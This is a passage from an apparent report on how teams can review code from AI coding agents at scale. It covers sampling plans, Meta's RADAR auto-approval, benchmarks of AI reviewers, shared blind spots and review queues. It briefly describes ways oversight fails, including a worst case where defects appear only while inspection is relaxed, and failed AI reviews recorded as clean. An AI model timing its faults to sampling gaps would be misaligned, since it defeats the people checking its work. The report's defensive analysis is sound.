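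The researchers then followed the 19,881 merged pull requests and looked for later bug fixes to the same files.

| | With documentation | Without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of files changed | 24.8 | 6.4 |
| Pull requests with a later fix within 30 days | 60% | 40% |
| Changed code files with a later fix within 30 days | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| Changed code files with a later fix within 90 days | 14.9% | 16.6% |

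When De Michele and Tantithamthavorn compared single files, the undocumented ones were more likely to need a later fix. Documented pull requests appear worse than undocumented ones largely because they are larger. If every file had the same 15% chance of a later fix, independently of the others, a pull request with 16 files would have a 93% chance of needing at least one, and a pull request with four files would have a 48% chance.

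The researchers recommend that organisations trigger human review by size, for example above five files, and treat missing documentation as another sign of risk. The evidence supports neither rule strongly. They did not test the five-file limit, and larger pull requests had more later fixes partly because they touched more files, even though their code may have been no worse. At 90 days, the share of files that had needed a fix was 1.7 percentage points higher for undocumented files than for documented ones, so reviewers who read 1,000 undocumented files instead of 1,000 documented ones would see only 17 more that later needed a fix. The gap was wider for edits of one to five lines, at 15.6% against 11.9%, which makes documentation useful for finding risky edits that a size limit never flags.

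A later fix to a file may also be unrelated to the pull request, and the comparison did not control for the agent or the type of task. Both affect how often documentation is missing. The share of pull requests without documentation ranged from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin, and restructuring often needs no documentation. If a team used missing documentation as a trigger for review, switching agents could increase its review load by half without any change in quality.

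### Full review until a source earns sampling

Tiers and size limits don't account for how well an agent has been doing. A source track record is the past outcomes of changes from one agent, agent version or task template, and it can set how much of that source's next work people read.

Factories have used a simple rule to set the depth of inspection since 1943, when Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published his continuous sampling plan. Hryniewicz (2011) reviews the plan and its many variants in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*. When the plan is applied to code, reviewers read every change from a source until i changes in a row are clean, then read a random fraction f of the changes that follow. As soon as they find a defect in one of these, they go back to reading every change until another i in a row are clean.

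Suppose each change is defective with probability p, and let q = 1 − p. Full review lasts for u changes on average, and sampling continues for v changes until reviewers find a defect:

u = (1 − qⁱ) / (p × qⁱ), and v = 1 / (f × p).

Reviewers read all u changes and a fraction f of the v changes, so the share they read in the long run is

F = (u + f × v) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f) × qⁱ).

With i = 20, f = 0.2 and a defect rate of 2%, full review lasts about 25 changes and sampling about 250, of which reviewers read 50. They read 75 of every 275 changes, or 27%. At a defect rate of 10%, full review lasts about 72 changes and sampling only 50, so the share rises to 67%. The team doesn't need a risk model or to know the defect rate to get this increase.

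| Defect rate of the source | Share reviewed | Share of all changes that merge with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 41% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 96% | 0.9% |

The last column peaks at about 3.4%, when the defect rate is 8%. At higher defect rates, the extra reviewing outweighs the extra defects. Dodge called this peak the average outgoing quality limit, and a team can choose i and f to set this limit.

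The plan catches more defects by shifting review towards sources with higher defect rates. It does not help reviewers find the bad changes within a source. At a steady defect rate of 2%, they read 27% of the changes and catch 27% of the defects, the same as if they chose changes at random. If one agent has a defect rate of 2% and another 10%, and each opens 100 changes a day, reviewers following the plan read about 94 of the 200 changes and catch 7.3 of the 12 defects on average. Reading the same number of changes, split evenly between the agents, would catch 5.7.

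New sources need many reviews. A source with a 10% defect rate has a 12% chance of getting through its first 20 changes without a defect, so a clean run of 20 is weak evidence and the team depends on continued sampling for protection. A team with 50 task templates would need at least 1,000 reviews to get them all past the first 20 changes, which would take 25 working days at 40 reviews a day. Grouping similar templates reduces the number of reviews, but a good record on wording changes should not earn lighter review for database work. Changes in the high-consequence tier should get full review whatever their source's record.

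### What the sampling plan assumes

The figures above assume that reviewers find every defect in the changes they read. If they catch only half, a source with a defect rate of 10% looks like one with 5%. Reviewers then read 41% of its changes instead of 67%, and 7.9% of all its changes merge with a defect instead of 3.3%. Careless reviewing therefore leads to less reviewing under this plan. Reviewers also have a reason to be lenient, because reporting no defects in a run of changes shortens their queue.

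The standards body ASTM (2011) addresses this in its industrial standard for continuous sampling with a "checking inspection", which re-examines a sample of already inspected units to see whether the inspectors missed anything. A software team could have a second person reread some approved changes without seeing the first reviewer's comments, or plant known defects as in the test for estimating d.

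Dodge also assumed that production was in "statistical control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. With coding agents, that probability can change when a vendor replaces the model, and defects are not independent when one faulty template produces ten copies of a mistake.

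Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without statistical control the plan still guarantees a limit, but a different one. Hryniewicz gives it as (1 − f) / (1 + i × f), which is 16% for i = 20 and f = 0.2. In the worst case, every change is sound during full review and defective during sampling. Reviewers sample one change in five, so on average four defective changes merge unread before they catch one. Full review then resumes and passes 20 clean changes, so 4 in every 25 changes merge with a defect. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this case unrealistic because it needs an "evil demon" who knows when inspectors have relaxed.

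An agent update during the sampling phase is a milder and more plausible version of this problem. Reviewers read one change in five, so an average of four defects merge before they find one, whatever the new defect rate. They find it sooner if the rate is higher. The chance of finding nothing in N changes is (1 − f × p)ᴺ, where f is the fraction of changes reviewed and p is the defect rate. A jump to a 10% defect rate therefore has a 13% chance of going unnoticed for 100 changes. Raising f to 0.3 reduces that to about 5%. Returning to full review as soon as the agent's version changes avoids the problem, provided the vendor announces the update.

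Copied mistakes are less of a problem for random sampling than for a risk score. If ten branches contain the same fault, a random sample of one in five has an 11% chance of missing all of them, compared with about a third for the risk score in the earlier example. Derman and colleagues also studied a variant in which an inspector who finds a defect goes back and checks the rest of that batch. This suits software well because engineers can still reread or revert code after it is merged.

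Dodge's original rule switches from light to full review after a single defect, which Hryniewicz calls its weakest point. For a source with a 2% defect rate and 50 changes a day, the rule would trigger full review about every five working days. Under a later version, CSP-2, inspectors keep sampling after the first defect and return to full review only if they find a second one soon afterwards. CSP-3 also has them check the next four items immediately after the first defect, which protects better against a sudden decline in quality.

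In *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, Girshick (1948) describes a plan that limits the defects left after inspection, even when the defect rate changes. He reports that the US Census Bureau used it to control errors in coding and punching cards. The inspector divides the work into segments of k items and checks one random item from each. After finding m defects, the inspector counts the segments sampled so far. If there are fewer than N, the inspector fully inspects enough of the following segments to bring the total to N. The long-run share of items left defective can't exceed (k − 1)/k × m/N.

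With k = 5, m = 2 and N = 50, this limit is 3.2%. If reviewers find their second defect after 20 segments, or 100 changes, they read all of the next 150 changes. They read about 24% of changes at a steady defect rate of 2% and 68% at 10%, which is similar to the workload under Dodge's plan. The guarantee still requires reviewers to recognise defects. It also covers only the long-run average, and Girshick warns that clustered defects can leave the output "spotty", with some bad stretches. A customer could therefore meet ten copies of one fault on the same day even if the average stays within the limit.

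### How Meta combines these rules

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) combines fixed exclusions, track records, the Diff Risk Score and an AI reviewer to decide which diffs can merge without human review. Adams and colleagues explain that Meta built it because, in one year, significant lines per merged human diff rose by 105.9% and diffs per developer rose by 51%, while the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth in diffs to agents.

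The rules depend on where a diff comes from. A codemod is a program or configuration that edits code in many places. A runbook is a set of prepared instructions that RACER, Meta's coding agent, uses for one type of task, such as removing unused code. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

| Source | Approved in advance | Share of diffs that the risk score lets through | AI review of each diff | Track record and daily cap |
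|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | The transformation | Score not used | No | No |
| Codemod that uses a language model | The configuration | Safest 20% | Yes | No |
| RACER runbook | The runbook | Safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record, otherwise 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Human author | Role, experience and on-call duties | Safest 5% by default | Yes | No |

To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, had few reverts and human rejections, and merged a minimum number of diffs. RADAR blocks a runbook with a history of reverts even if it lets through another that makes identical edits. Meta permanently excludes some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Each runbook also has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 diffs to 2,000 for those with established records.

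A qualifying diff must then pass several checks. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting rules and code that needs additional reviews, then applies the risk-score threshold. Next, an AI reviewer reads the diff and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, or risky ones, such as a logic error or a security flaw. To approve the diff, the AI reviewer must find only safe edits and rate its confidence at least 8 out of 10. An approved diff merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If the diff fails any check, it goes to a human reviewer.

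A diff written by a human can be merged immediately if it passes the checks, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it meets stricter criteria, it can be merged without the later review too.

One organisation within Meta, called OrgA in the paper, sets the threshold for automated diffs so loosely that it in effect bypasses the risk score and relies on the AI reviewer. Elsewhere the paper lists the usual 50% and 20% thresholds for OrgA, so its exact practice is unclear. If OrgA does bypass the score, RADAR can operate without a useful one. The paper doesn't show whether this is safe, because it gives no separate results for OrgA.

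The caps limit how much harm a runbook can do before anyone notices. If a runbook starts producing defects in 5% of its diffs and engineers take three days to stop it, a cap of 10 diffs a day lets through one or two defective diffs, while a cap of 2,000 lets through 300. But a low cap also limits the evidence about a runbook's safety. With a cap of 10, a runbook merges at most 600 diffs in 60 days. Even if none of them causes an incident, engineers can conclude only that its incident rate is probably below 0.5%, which is about three times the average in Meta's 2023 test.

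RADAR relies more than Dodge's plan on problems that surface by themselves. Adams and colleagues describe no random human review of the diffs it merges. As a runbook earns more automatic approvals, people see fewer of its diffs, so a low rejection rate becomes weaker evidence. The listed criteria also don't require restarting a runbook's record when Meta replaces the model behind RACER, even though the old model produced that record.

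### RADAR's results

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues report that its diffs had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs. These are the largest published results for a system of this kind, and they show that it can take over much routine review without an obvious disaster.

RADAR selects diffs that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so these figures don't show that automatic review is 50 times safer than human review. In Meta's 2023 test, before RADAR existed, the half of diffs with lower risk scores had about one eighth the incident rate of the other half. RADAR's other checks narrow the selection further. Nobody assigned diffs to RADAR or to people at random, so the paper's data can't be used to separate the effect of review from the effect of selection.

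The one-fiftieth figure also seems to rest on few incidents. If other diffs still caused incidents at the 2023 rate, the figure would imply about 11 incidents among the merged diffs, and chance could move the ratio by almost a factor of two in either direction. Both rates in the results table are per reviewed diff, and the reviewed diffs include about 204,000 that RADAR did not merge. If none of those merged by another route, the rates per merged diff would be about 1.6 times as high. Experts who examined the incidents apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, but they were judging in hindsight.

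Meta also relaxed a threshold, from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, but the paper gives no approval rate from before the change. It reports revert and incident rates only for the whole period, which could hide a worsening after the change or after an update to RACER. The results therefore don't show whether the risk score lost accuracy over time.

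Adams and colleagues state that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but no duration can fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 times as long (a 70% reduction with RADAR) or 4.3 times as long (a 77% reduction). They also report a 35% reduction in the median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review, which is arithmetically possible.

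PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library that began at Meta, has adopted the design with narrower rules. In its guide to AI coding, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open-source version that limits automatic approval to maintainers who can already approve changes to the affected files, because RADAR is "predicated on trust of the author". InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system is now in use. A team without Meta's volume of records could also start by relying on a person who knows the code and takes responsibility for it.

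### Approving a transformation once

When many changes come from the same transformation, a team can review the transformation instead of each change. Meta does this for codemods that apply fixed rules. Once engineers have approved the transformation, its diffs skip the AI reviewer and the risk score.

Suppose the earlier migration from `datetime.utcnow()` to `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` produces 60 changes. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take ten hours. Reading the program that makes the edits might instead take two hours, and checking ten of its results another hour and 40 minutes.

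The reviewer mainly needs to find where the replacement would be wrong. The old function returns a time without a time zone, and the new one includes the zone. Python raises an error if code checks which of the two kinds is earlier. If three of the 60 files compare the result with a time stored in the database without a zone, those three will fail. A random check of ten results would miss all three 57% of the time. It is better to check results that differ from one another, and to have the program that makes the replacements skip any file where it finds such a comparison, so that a person can handle it.

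This works because a program with fixed rules always makes the same edit to the same code. A language model may edit the same code differently each time, even with the same instructions, so Meta approves the configuration of an AI codemod in advance but still checks each diff. A team can often avoid this inconsistency by asking the agent to write the transformation program instead of making the 60 edits itself. People then review one program, which runs without the agent.

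Approval should apply only to the exact version that people reviewed. If someone edits the program, it needs another review. A runbook's version includes the model as well as the instructions, so a model update should end the approval and return the runbook's changes to full review.

One approval also concentrates the risk, because a fault the reviewer overlooks in the recipe reaches every file. For codemods with fixed rules, RADAR has no per-diff AI review or daily cap that might catch or slow it. Adams and colleagues don't report separate results for these diffs. A team can limit the damage by merging three of the 60 changes first, running them in production for a day and then releasing the rest. If one fails, engineers correct the program and run it again, which is usually quicker than repairing 60 separate edits.

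## How far can AI reviewers replace scarce human review?

Tiers, sampling and approved transformations reduce how much people have to read. A team can also have an AI system read every change, since an AI review usually takes minutes and costs a few dollars or less. What the team does with the result determines how much human time this saves and how many defects get through.

The team can show the AI reviewer's comments to a person who still reads the change. It can have the AI reviewer screen changes first, sending those it rejects back to the agent and the rest to a person. Or it can let the AI reviewer approve changes that no person reads, as Meta's RADAR does for diffs that pass its other checks. An AI reviewer can miss a defect or raise a false alarm, and how much harm each error does depends on the use.

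| Use | A missed defect | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comments for a person | The person may still find it, unless they read only what the comments mention | Takes up reading time and draws attention away from real defects |
| Filter before human review | Reaches a person along with the sound changes | Makes the agent redo sound work |
| Approval without a person | Merges | Sends a sound change to a person |

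An AI reviewer that raises many false alarms but misses little would therefore be an irritating commenter and a fairly safe approver.

### How many known bugs review agents find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured missed defects with CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,800 code changes that each contain a human-confirmed bug. Of these changes, 1,000 came from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two large repositories at one company. In half of the open-source changes, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug was fixed only after the merge, and the researchers traced the fix back to the change using SZZ and a language model. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 valid.

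Each review agent received the change, its title and description, and the repository without any later history. The instructions did not mention that the change contained a bug. The agent listed its findings in order of severity, and three language models voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. The table shows how often the bug was among the first five findings for the open-source changes.

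| Model | Bugs that human reviewers had found | Bugs that had escaped | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

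Averaged over both groups, Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model five months older. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the company's own repositories. There, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop in performance.

The benchmark can't show whether Opus 5 is a better reviewer than a person. Human reviewers found exactly half of the open-source bugs because the researchers chose half of their sample from bugs that reviewers had found.

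It doesn't measure false alarms either. Every change contains a known bug, so there are no sound changes to test, and a finding that doesn't match the known bug may describe another real fault. The number of findings does indicate the reading load. If Opus 5 wrote as many findings per change on the example day, reviewers would receive about 1,250 for the 200 changes. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers in that study acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

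### Why the agents missed defects

When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the six strongest models, agents opened the defective file in 95.6% of runs and wrote a finding about it in 80.2%, but described the actual bug in only 56.2%.

The AI reviewers mostly read and searched the code, and ran it in only 8% of their steps. When reviewing one change to GitExtensions, a program for managing repositories, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test to prove that the released files lacked a library.

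The reviewing agents also trusted misleading text. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description both described the intended behaviour, and every model accepted a condition that did something else. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the defective line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. This could matter more when an agent writes the code, the comments and the description, since all three can contain the same misunderstanding.

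In a regression on all the runs, the odds of detection fell by about 40% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. The odds were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the change itself, and about half as high if the change was meant to fix another bug. Agents may concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks.

### Comments that help a person

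Developers like AI review, but it has not clearly eased their review load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill, draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and on 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. In the survey, 82% had used AI for review themselves. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. 68% said their reviews had become faster, and 11% said they had become slower.

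However, none of the researchers' four measures of how much respondents used AI review or saw its comments was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes. Respondents who used AI review themselves reported slightly more difficulty.

This is an association, so it doesn't show that AI review creates work or fails to save time. The interviews suggest that developers often turn to AI because their queues are already long. AI may have helped them even if they remained further behind than colleagues who had less to review.

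Other answers suggest where some of the saved time goes. Among respondents, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, 53% said the comments were too long or complex that often, and 28% said they were difficult or slow to check that often. Most reviewers (79%) used AI to understand a change, but only 13% used it to decide which changes to read first. Reading every change alongside an AI summary may be faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of changes in the queue.

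AI comments can also make human review less thorough. Among respondents, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Reviewers who look only where the comments point will miss any defects the AI reviewer missed.

### A filter before human approval

*When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) treats AI screening as a decision about capacity. In the paper's model, agents produce outputs, an AI judge screens some or all of them, and a person must approve every output before release. If the judge or the person rejects an output, the agent must redo it.

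Let α be the share of outputs that are wrong, β₁ the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects, and β₂ the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The judge then accepts a share

a = (1 − α)(1 − β₁) + α × β₂

of what it screens, and the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

q = (1 − α)(1 − β₁) / a.

Suppose 30% of changes need correction, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct changes and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 69% of all changes, and 91% of those are correct. If people review only the accepted changes, 40 reviews a day lead to 36.5 approvals instead of 28, an increase of 30%. If only 5% of changes are wrong, approvals rise only from 38 to 39.5. The filter saves little human time when most changes are correct, because people still have to read the correct ones.

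Screening also uses up the agents' capacity. Suppose the agents can make at most 100 attempts a day, the judge can screen all of them, and 30% need correction. The table applies Lin and Zhang's formulas to this example.

| Human reviews available per day | Best share to screen | Approved at the best share | Approved if the judge screens everything | Approved if it screens nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
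| 40 | 100% | 36.5 | 36.5 | 28 |
| 80 | 65% | 65.5 | 63 | 56 |
| 100 | 0% | 70 | 63 | 70 |

With 40 human reviews, people are the bottleneck, and the agents have time to redo the 10% of correct outputs that the judge wrongly rejects. With 100, people could review every attempt themselves, so the judge only creates extra work. In between, the team does best when the judge screens part of the output, even if it is idle the rest of the time. Lin and Zhang also find that when human reviewers are scarce, the judge should screen the tasks on which it rarely accepts bad work, but when agents are scarce, it should screen those on which it rarely rejects good work.

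The model assumes that people always judge correctly, so it maximises the number of approved changes and does not account for escaped defects. In its basic form, it also assumes that a new attempt is as likely to be wrong as the first, but a bad rejection can make the next attempt worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this with AI judges that had not seen the material an output had to respect. It reports that revising in response to such a judge made the output worse on two of three collections of text. On the third, the loss could have been due to chance. A judge that has not seen a project's own rules could similarly lead an agent to break them.

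### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

If no person reads a change, any defect the AI reviewer misses can merge. Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports skipping human review only for narrow changes with little potential for harm. The detection rates they report may also be too high for agent-written code. Their benchmark includes changes from as far back as 2015, before coding agents existed, so many were written by people, whose mistakes may differ from a model's.

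Suppose an agent's changes contain ten defects and an AI reviewer normally misses 20% of defects. If the agent and the reviewer err independently, two defects remain on average. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spot on five of the defects, it misses all five and, on average, one of the others, so six remain. A second AI reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce the average from two to 0.4 in the first case, but only from six to 5.2 in the second if it had the same blind spot.

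With the password-reset limit, for example, the agent assumed that each network address belonged to one customer, and a reviewer built on the same model might well assume the same. This combination is common, since in 47% of answers to the LeadDev survey, the organisation relied on agents to review their own code.

A model from another developer may have different blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96, so they still shared some blind spots.

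The advantage of mixing models may come partly from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song also notes that nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to errors, that the Opus reviews lack raw output, and that other pairings of the same sessions gave less favourable results. The study is a single-author preprint, and only a third of its material was code.

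CRBugBench offers less support for mixing models. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average detection rate from 57.3% to 60.8%, while combining reviews by three different models achieved 59.8%. The benchmark also suggests that people and agents find some of the same bugs difficult. Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 36% of those that human reviewers had missed. Together, Opus 5 and the human reviewers would miss 18% of all the bugs, compared with 14% if their errors were independent.

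Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, ran a controlled pilot in which either Claude reviewed the work of OpenAI's Codex or Codex reviewed Claude's. The 20 completed tasks included locating bugs and answering questions about security. In eight of them (40%, 95% interval 19.1% to 63.9%), the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantively improved the answer.

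The pilot shows that a second provider's model can find important mistakes. It included no same-provider reviews, so it doesn't show whether that model finds more than the first provider's model would. An agent wrote all the tasks, which concerned a single codebase and asked for analysis, not code changes. A Claude model, not a person, decided which findings mattered, so it was judging text from its own model family in every task.

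Xu and Chen also found that their software counted some failed reviews as completed ones. Before they fixed it, a review counted as complete if the reviewer returned a plausible verdict, even if it had received only 1% of the material. They also set aside 25 observations from a later study because verdicts still counted when the program reported an error. If a missing or failed review can look like a clean one, a team could merge changes that no reviewer has read. A change should go to a person unless the system can confirm that the AI reviewer received all of it and finished without an error.

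### Confidence is another score that can drift

A team also needs a rule for when to accept an AI reviewer's approval. *Trust or Escalate* proposes using a model's confidence to decide when to trust its judgement, with a statistical guarantee of agreement with people. But a confidence rating that decides which changes people read is a risk score, and its link to real defects can change in the same ways as that of other risk scores.

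Suppose an AI reviewer approves a change when it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. It approves 1,000 changes, and five of them are defective. After a model update, it approves 1,400 similar changes, and 21 are defective. The threshold is still 8, but the defect rate among approved changes has tripled from 0.5% to 1.5%. An update to the agent that writes the code can have the same effect even if the reviewer stays the same.

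These numbers are invented, and none of the studies here tracked confidence ratings across a model update. But other outputs of AI reviewers do change between models. On CRBugBench, Opus 5 wrote more than twice as many findings per review as Opus 4.8, so a rule that approves changes with fewer than four findings would probably work very differently after the switch. Some newer models also found more bugs in total but missed some that older models had found. These losses were as high as 8.9% for some pairs of models, but at most 1.2% when the newer model was Opus 5.

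A severity label can also mean different things from different reviewers. In Song's experiment, the Claude reviewers labelled 54.5% of their correct findings and 28.2% of their false alarms as major or critical. For reviewers from other developers, the figures were 70.0% and 54.7%. A team that blocked every change with a major or critical finding would therefore get a different mix of real defects and false alarms if it switched reviewers. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real defects other than the planted ones.

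According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), teams commonly compare an AI judge with experts once, then deploy it without collecting more expert labels. The paper proposes combining the judge's ratings with a carefully chosen sample of human ratings. In a simple version of this method, the AI reviewer rates every change, people rate a random sample, and the team corrects the overall result by the average difference between the human and AI ratings in that sample.

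The earlier audit found six defective changes in a random 300 of 10,000. Suppose an AI reviewer had approved all 10,000, then reread them with more computing time and marked 100 (1%) as defective, including four of the 300. The audit found two more defective changes in the sample than the AI reviewer did, a difference of 0.7%. Adding this to the AI reviewer's 1% gives a corrected estimate of 1.7% for the defect rate. If the AI reviewer usually agrees with people, this estimate varies less by chance than one based on the audit alone.

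## What should happen when branches arrive faster than people can review them?

The formula for review value assumes that changes merge even if nobody reads them. Many teams instead hold every branch until a person approves it, so when reviewers fall behind, fixes reach users late and waiting branches go out of date. AI reviewers can shorten some reviews, but if agents still open branches faster than people can approve them, the queue keeps growing regardless of the order in which people review the branches.

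### Why a better order can't clear the queue

The simplest model of a queue has one server, here a review team that handles one branch at a time and completes μ = 20 a day on average. Branches arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a day. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Every branch stays until somebody reviews it, and the reviewers work at the same pace however long the queue gets. If λ is less than μ, the mean time from opening a branch to the end of its review is

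W = 1 / (μ − λ).

With 16 arrivals a day, this time is a quarter of a day. With 19, it is a whole day, so a 19% increase in arrivals quadruples it. With 22, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows by two branches a day on average, reaching about 60 after 30 working days.

Some of these assumptions don't hold in real queues. Engineers often start several agents at once, and these bursts make waits longer than the formula predicts. Reviewers may also speed up under pressure, which keeps the queue short but lets more defects through.

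Changing the review order only changes which branches wait. If reviewers can handle 20 branches a day and 19 arrive, a branch waits 0.95 days on average before its review starts. If 12 of the 19 rank as important and reviewers always take those first, the important ones wait 0.12 days and the other seven wait 2.4 days, but the average is still 0.95. If 22 arrive each day and 12 are important, only eight reviews are left for the other ten, so the backlog consists entirely of low-ranked branches. If important branches fill all 20 reviews, the rest get none, which is called starvation.

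### What waiting does to a branch

While a branch waits, other changes merge. If one of them edits the same lines, Git, which stores the code's history, can't combine the two versions automatically and reports a conflict. In the example with 19 arrivals, about 45 changes merge while a low-ranked branch waits 2.4 days. If each has a 1% chance of conflicting with it, the branch has a 36% chance of at least one conflict, compared with 2% for an important branch. Someone then has to repair the branch and often review it again, which adds to the queue.

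Merge conflicts are common in agent-written pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 agent-written pull requests that were still open or had closed without merging, and 27.67% conflicted with their target branches. The rate for all agent-written pull requests is probably lower, since the sample leaves out those that merged. The study also doesn't show how many of the conflicts arose because pull requests were left waiting.

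*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) reports a more direct sign that a branch's age matters. In 79 of 167 conflicting pairs of agents' pull requests (47.3%), the two agents had edited no file in common. The branches had started from different versions of the main code, so one contained merged work that the other lacked. The researchers were able to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a shared starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. They could not tell how many of the older branches would have conflicted with the main code anyway.

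A team can keep low-priority branches from waiting indefinitely by using an ageing rule, which raises a branch's priority as it waits. In the earlier comparison, the scheduler change had a review value of 0.15 and the invoice change 1.20. If each day of waiting adds 0.1, the scheduler change overtakes a newly opened invoice change after 11 days. A simpler method is to reserve two of the day's 20 reviews for the oldest branches. Neither method adds review capacity, so in an overload the team also needs an expiry date, after which a branch goes back to its owner to be updated or closed.

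Elaborate ordering rules may add little. Jarmak replayed 11 weeks of records from a personal fleet of agents, covering 1,286 tasks, under several rules. The average time from arrival to completion, weighted by priority, was 6.84 hours when tasks were handled in order of arrival and 6.70 hours under simple priority. An index that combined four features did no better than simple priority. The improvement over arrival order came from the one group of workers that regularly had more work than it could handle. The records covered agent tasks rather than human reviews, but a team can test its own ordering rule in the same way. Jarmak advises setting the longest acceptable delay for each class of work before the test, so that a rule isn't judged better on its average while some work is left waiting too long.

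### Cost of delay divided by review time

When branches must wait for approval, the natural measure of a branch's urgency is its cost of delay, C, which is what the company loses for each hour the branch waits. Reviewers should start with the branch that has the highest C / t, where t is the time needed to review it.

A fix that costs $60 for each hour of delay might take two hours to review, while a small feature that costs $20 an hour takes 15 minutes. Reviewing the fix first delays the feature by two hours and costs $40. Reviewing the feature first delays the fix by 15 minutes and costs $15. Dividing the hourly cost of delay, C, by the review time in hours, t, gives 30 for the fix and 80 for the feature, so the feature should go first. In general, reviewing A before B is cheaper when C(B) × t(A) is less than C(A) × t(B), which means A has the higher ratio. Swapping two neighbours can lower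 the cost of any list that isn't sorted from highest C / t to lowest, so the sorted list is the cheapest.

This proof assumes that all the branches are already waiting, one reviewer or team reads them one at a time, the review times are known, and the loss from delaying each branch grows in proportion to its wait. The rule also minimises the long-run average loss from delay when branches arrive at random, as long as review capacity exceeds the arrival rate and reviewers finish each review before starting another.

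The rule can fail when the harm from delay jumps suddenly. Delaying a change needed for Friday's release may do no harm until Friday and a great deal afterwards. The rule can also fail when branches depend on each other, because a branch with a low C may be blocking three with a high C. In an overload, the rule still picks the best branches to review, but those with the lowest ratios never reach the front of the queue. The team does better to close them than to let them go stale.

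### Branches that belong together

A ranking treats each branch as a separate item, but agents' branches often overlap. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests were open at the same time as another one in the same repository. They tried merging one pair by the same agent from each of 601 repositories, and 19.8% of the pairs conflicted. For pairs by different agents, 41.7% conflicted, but they later withdrew the conclusion that mixing agents caused the difference. When they compared both kinds of pair within 60 repositories, the difference could have been due to chance.

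Git reports only conflicts in the text. Two branches can merge cleanly and still fail to build, for example when one adds a required input to a function and the other adds a call without it. The combined program can also run but behave wrongly. Suppose `reset_window()` returns 3600, the length of the password-reset limit in seconds. One branch changes it to return 60, the length in minutes, and updates every existing call. Another branch adds a page, in a new file, that calls the function and still expects seconds. Each branch works alone, but after the merge the new page enforces the limit for one minute instead of an hour.

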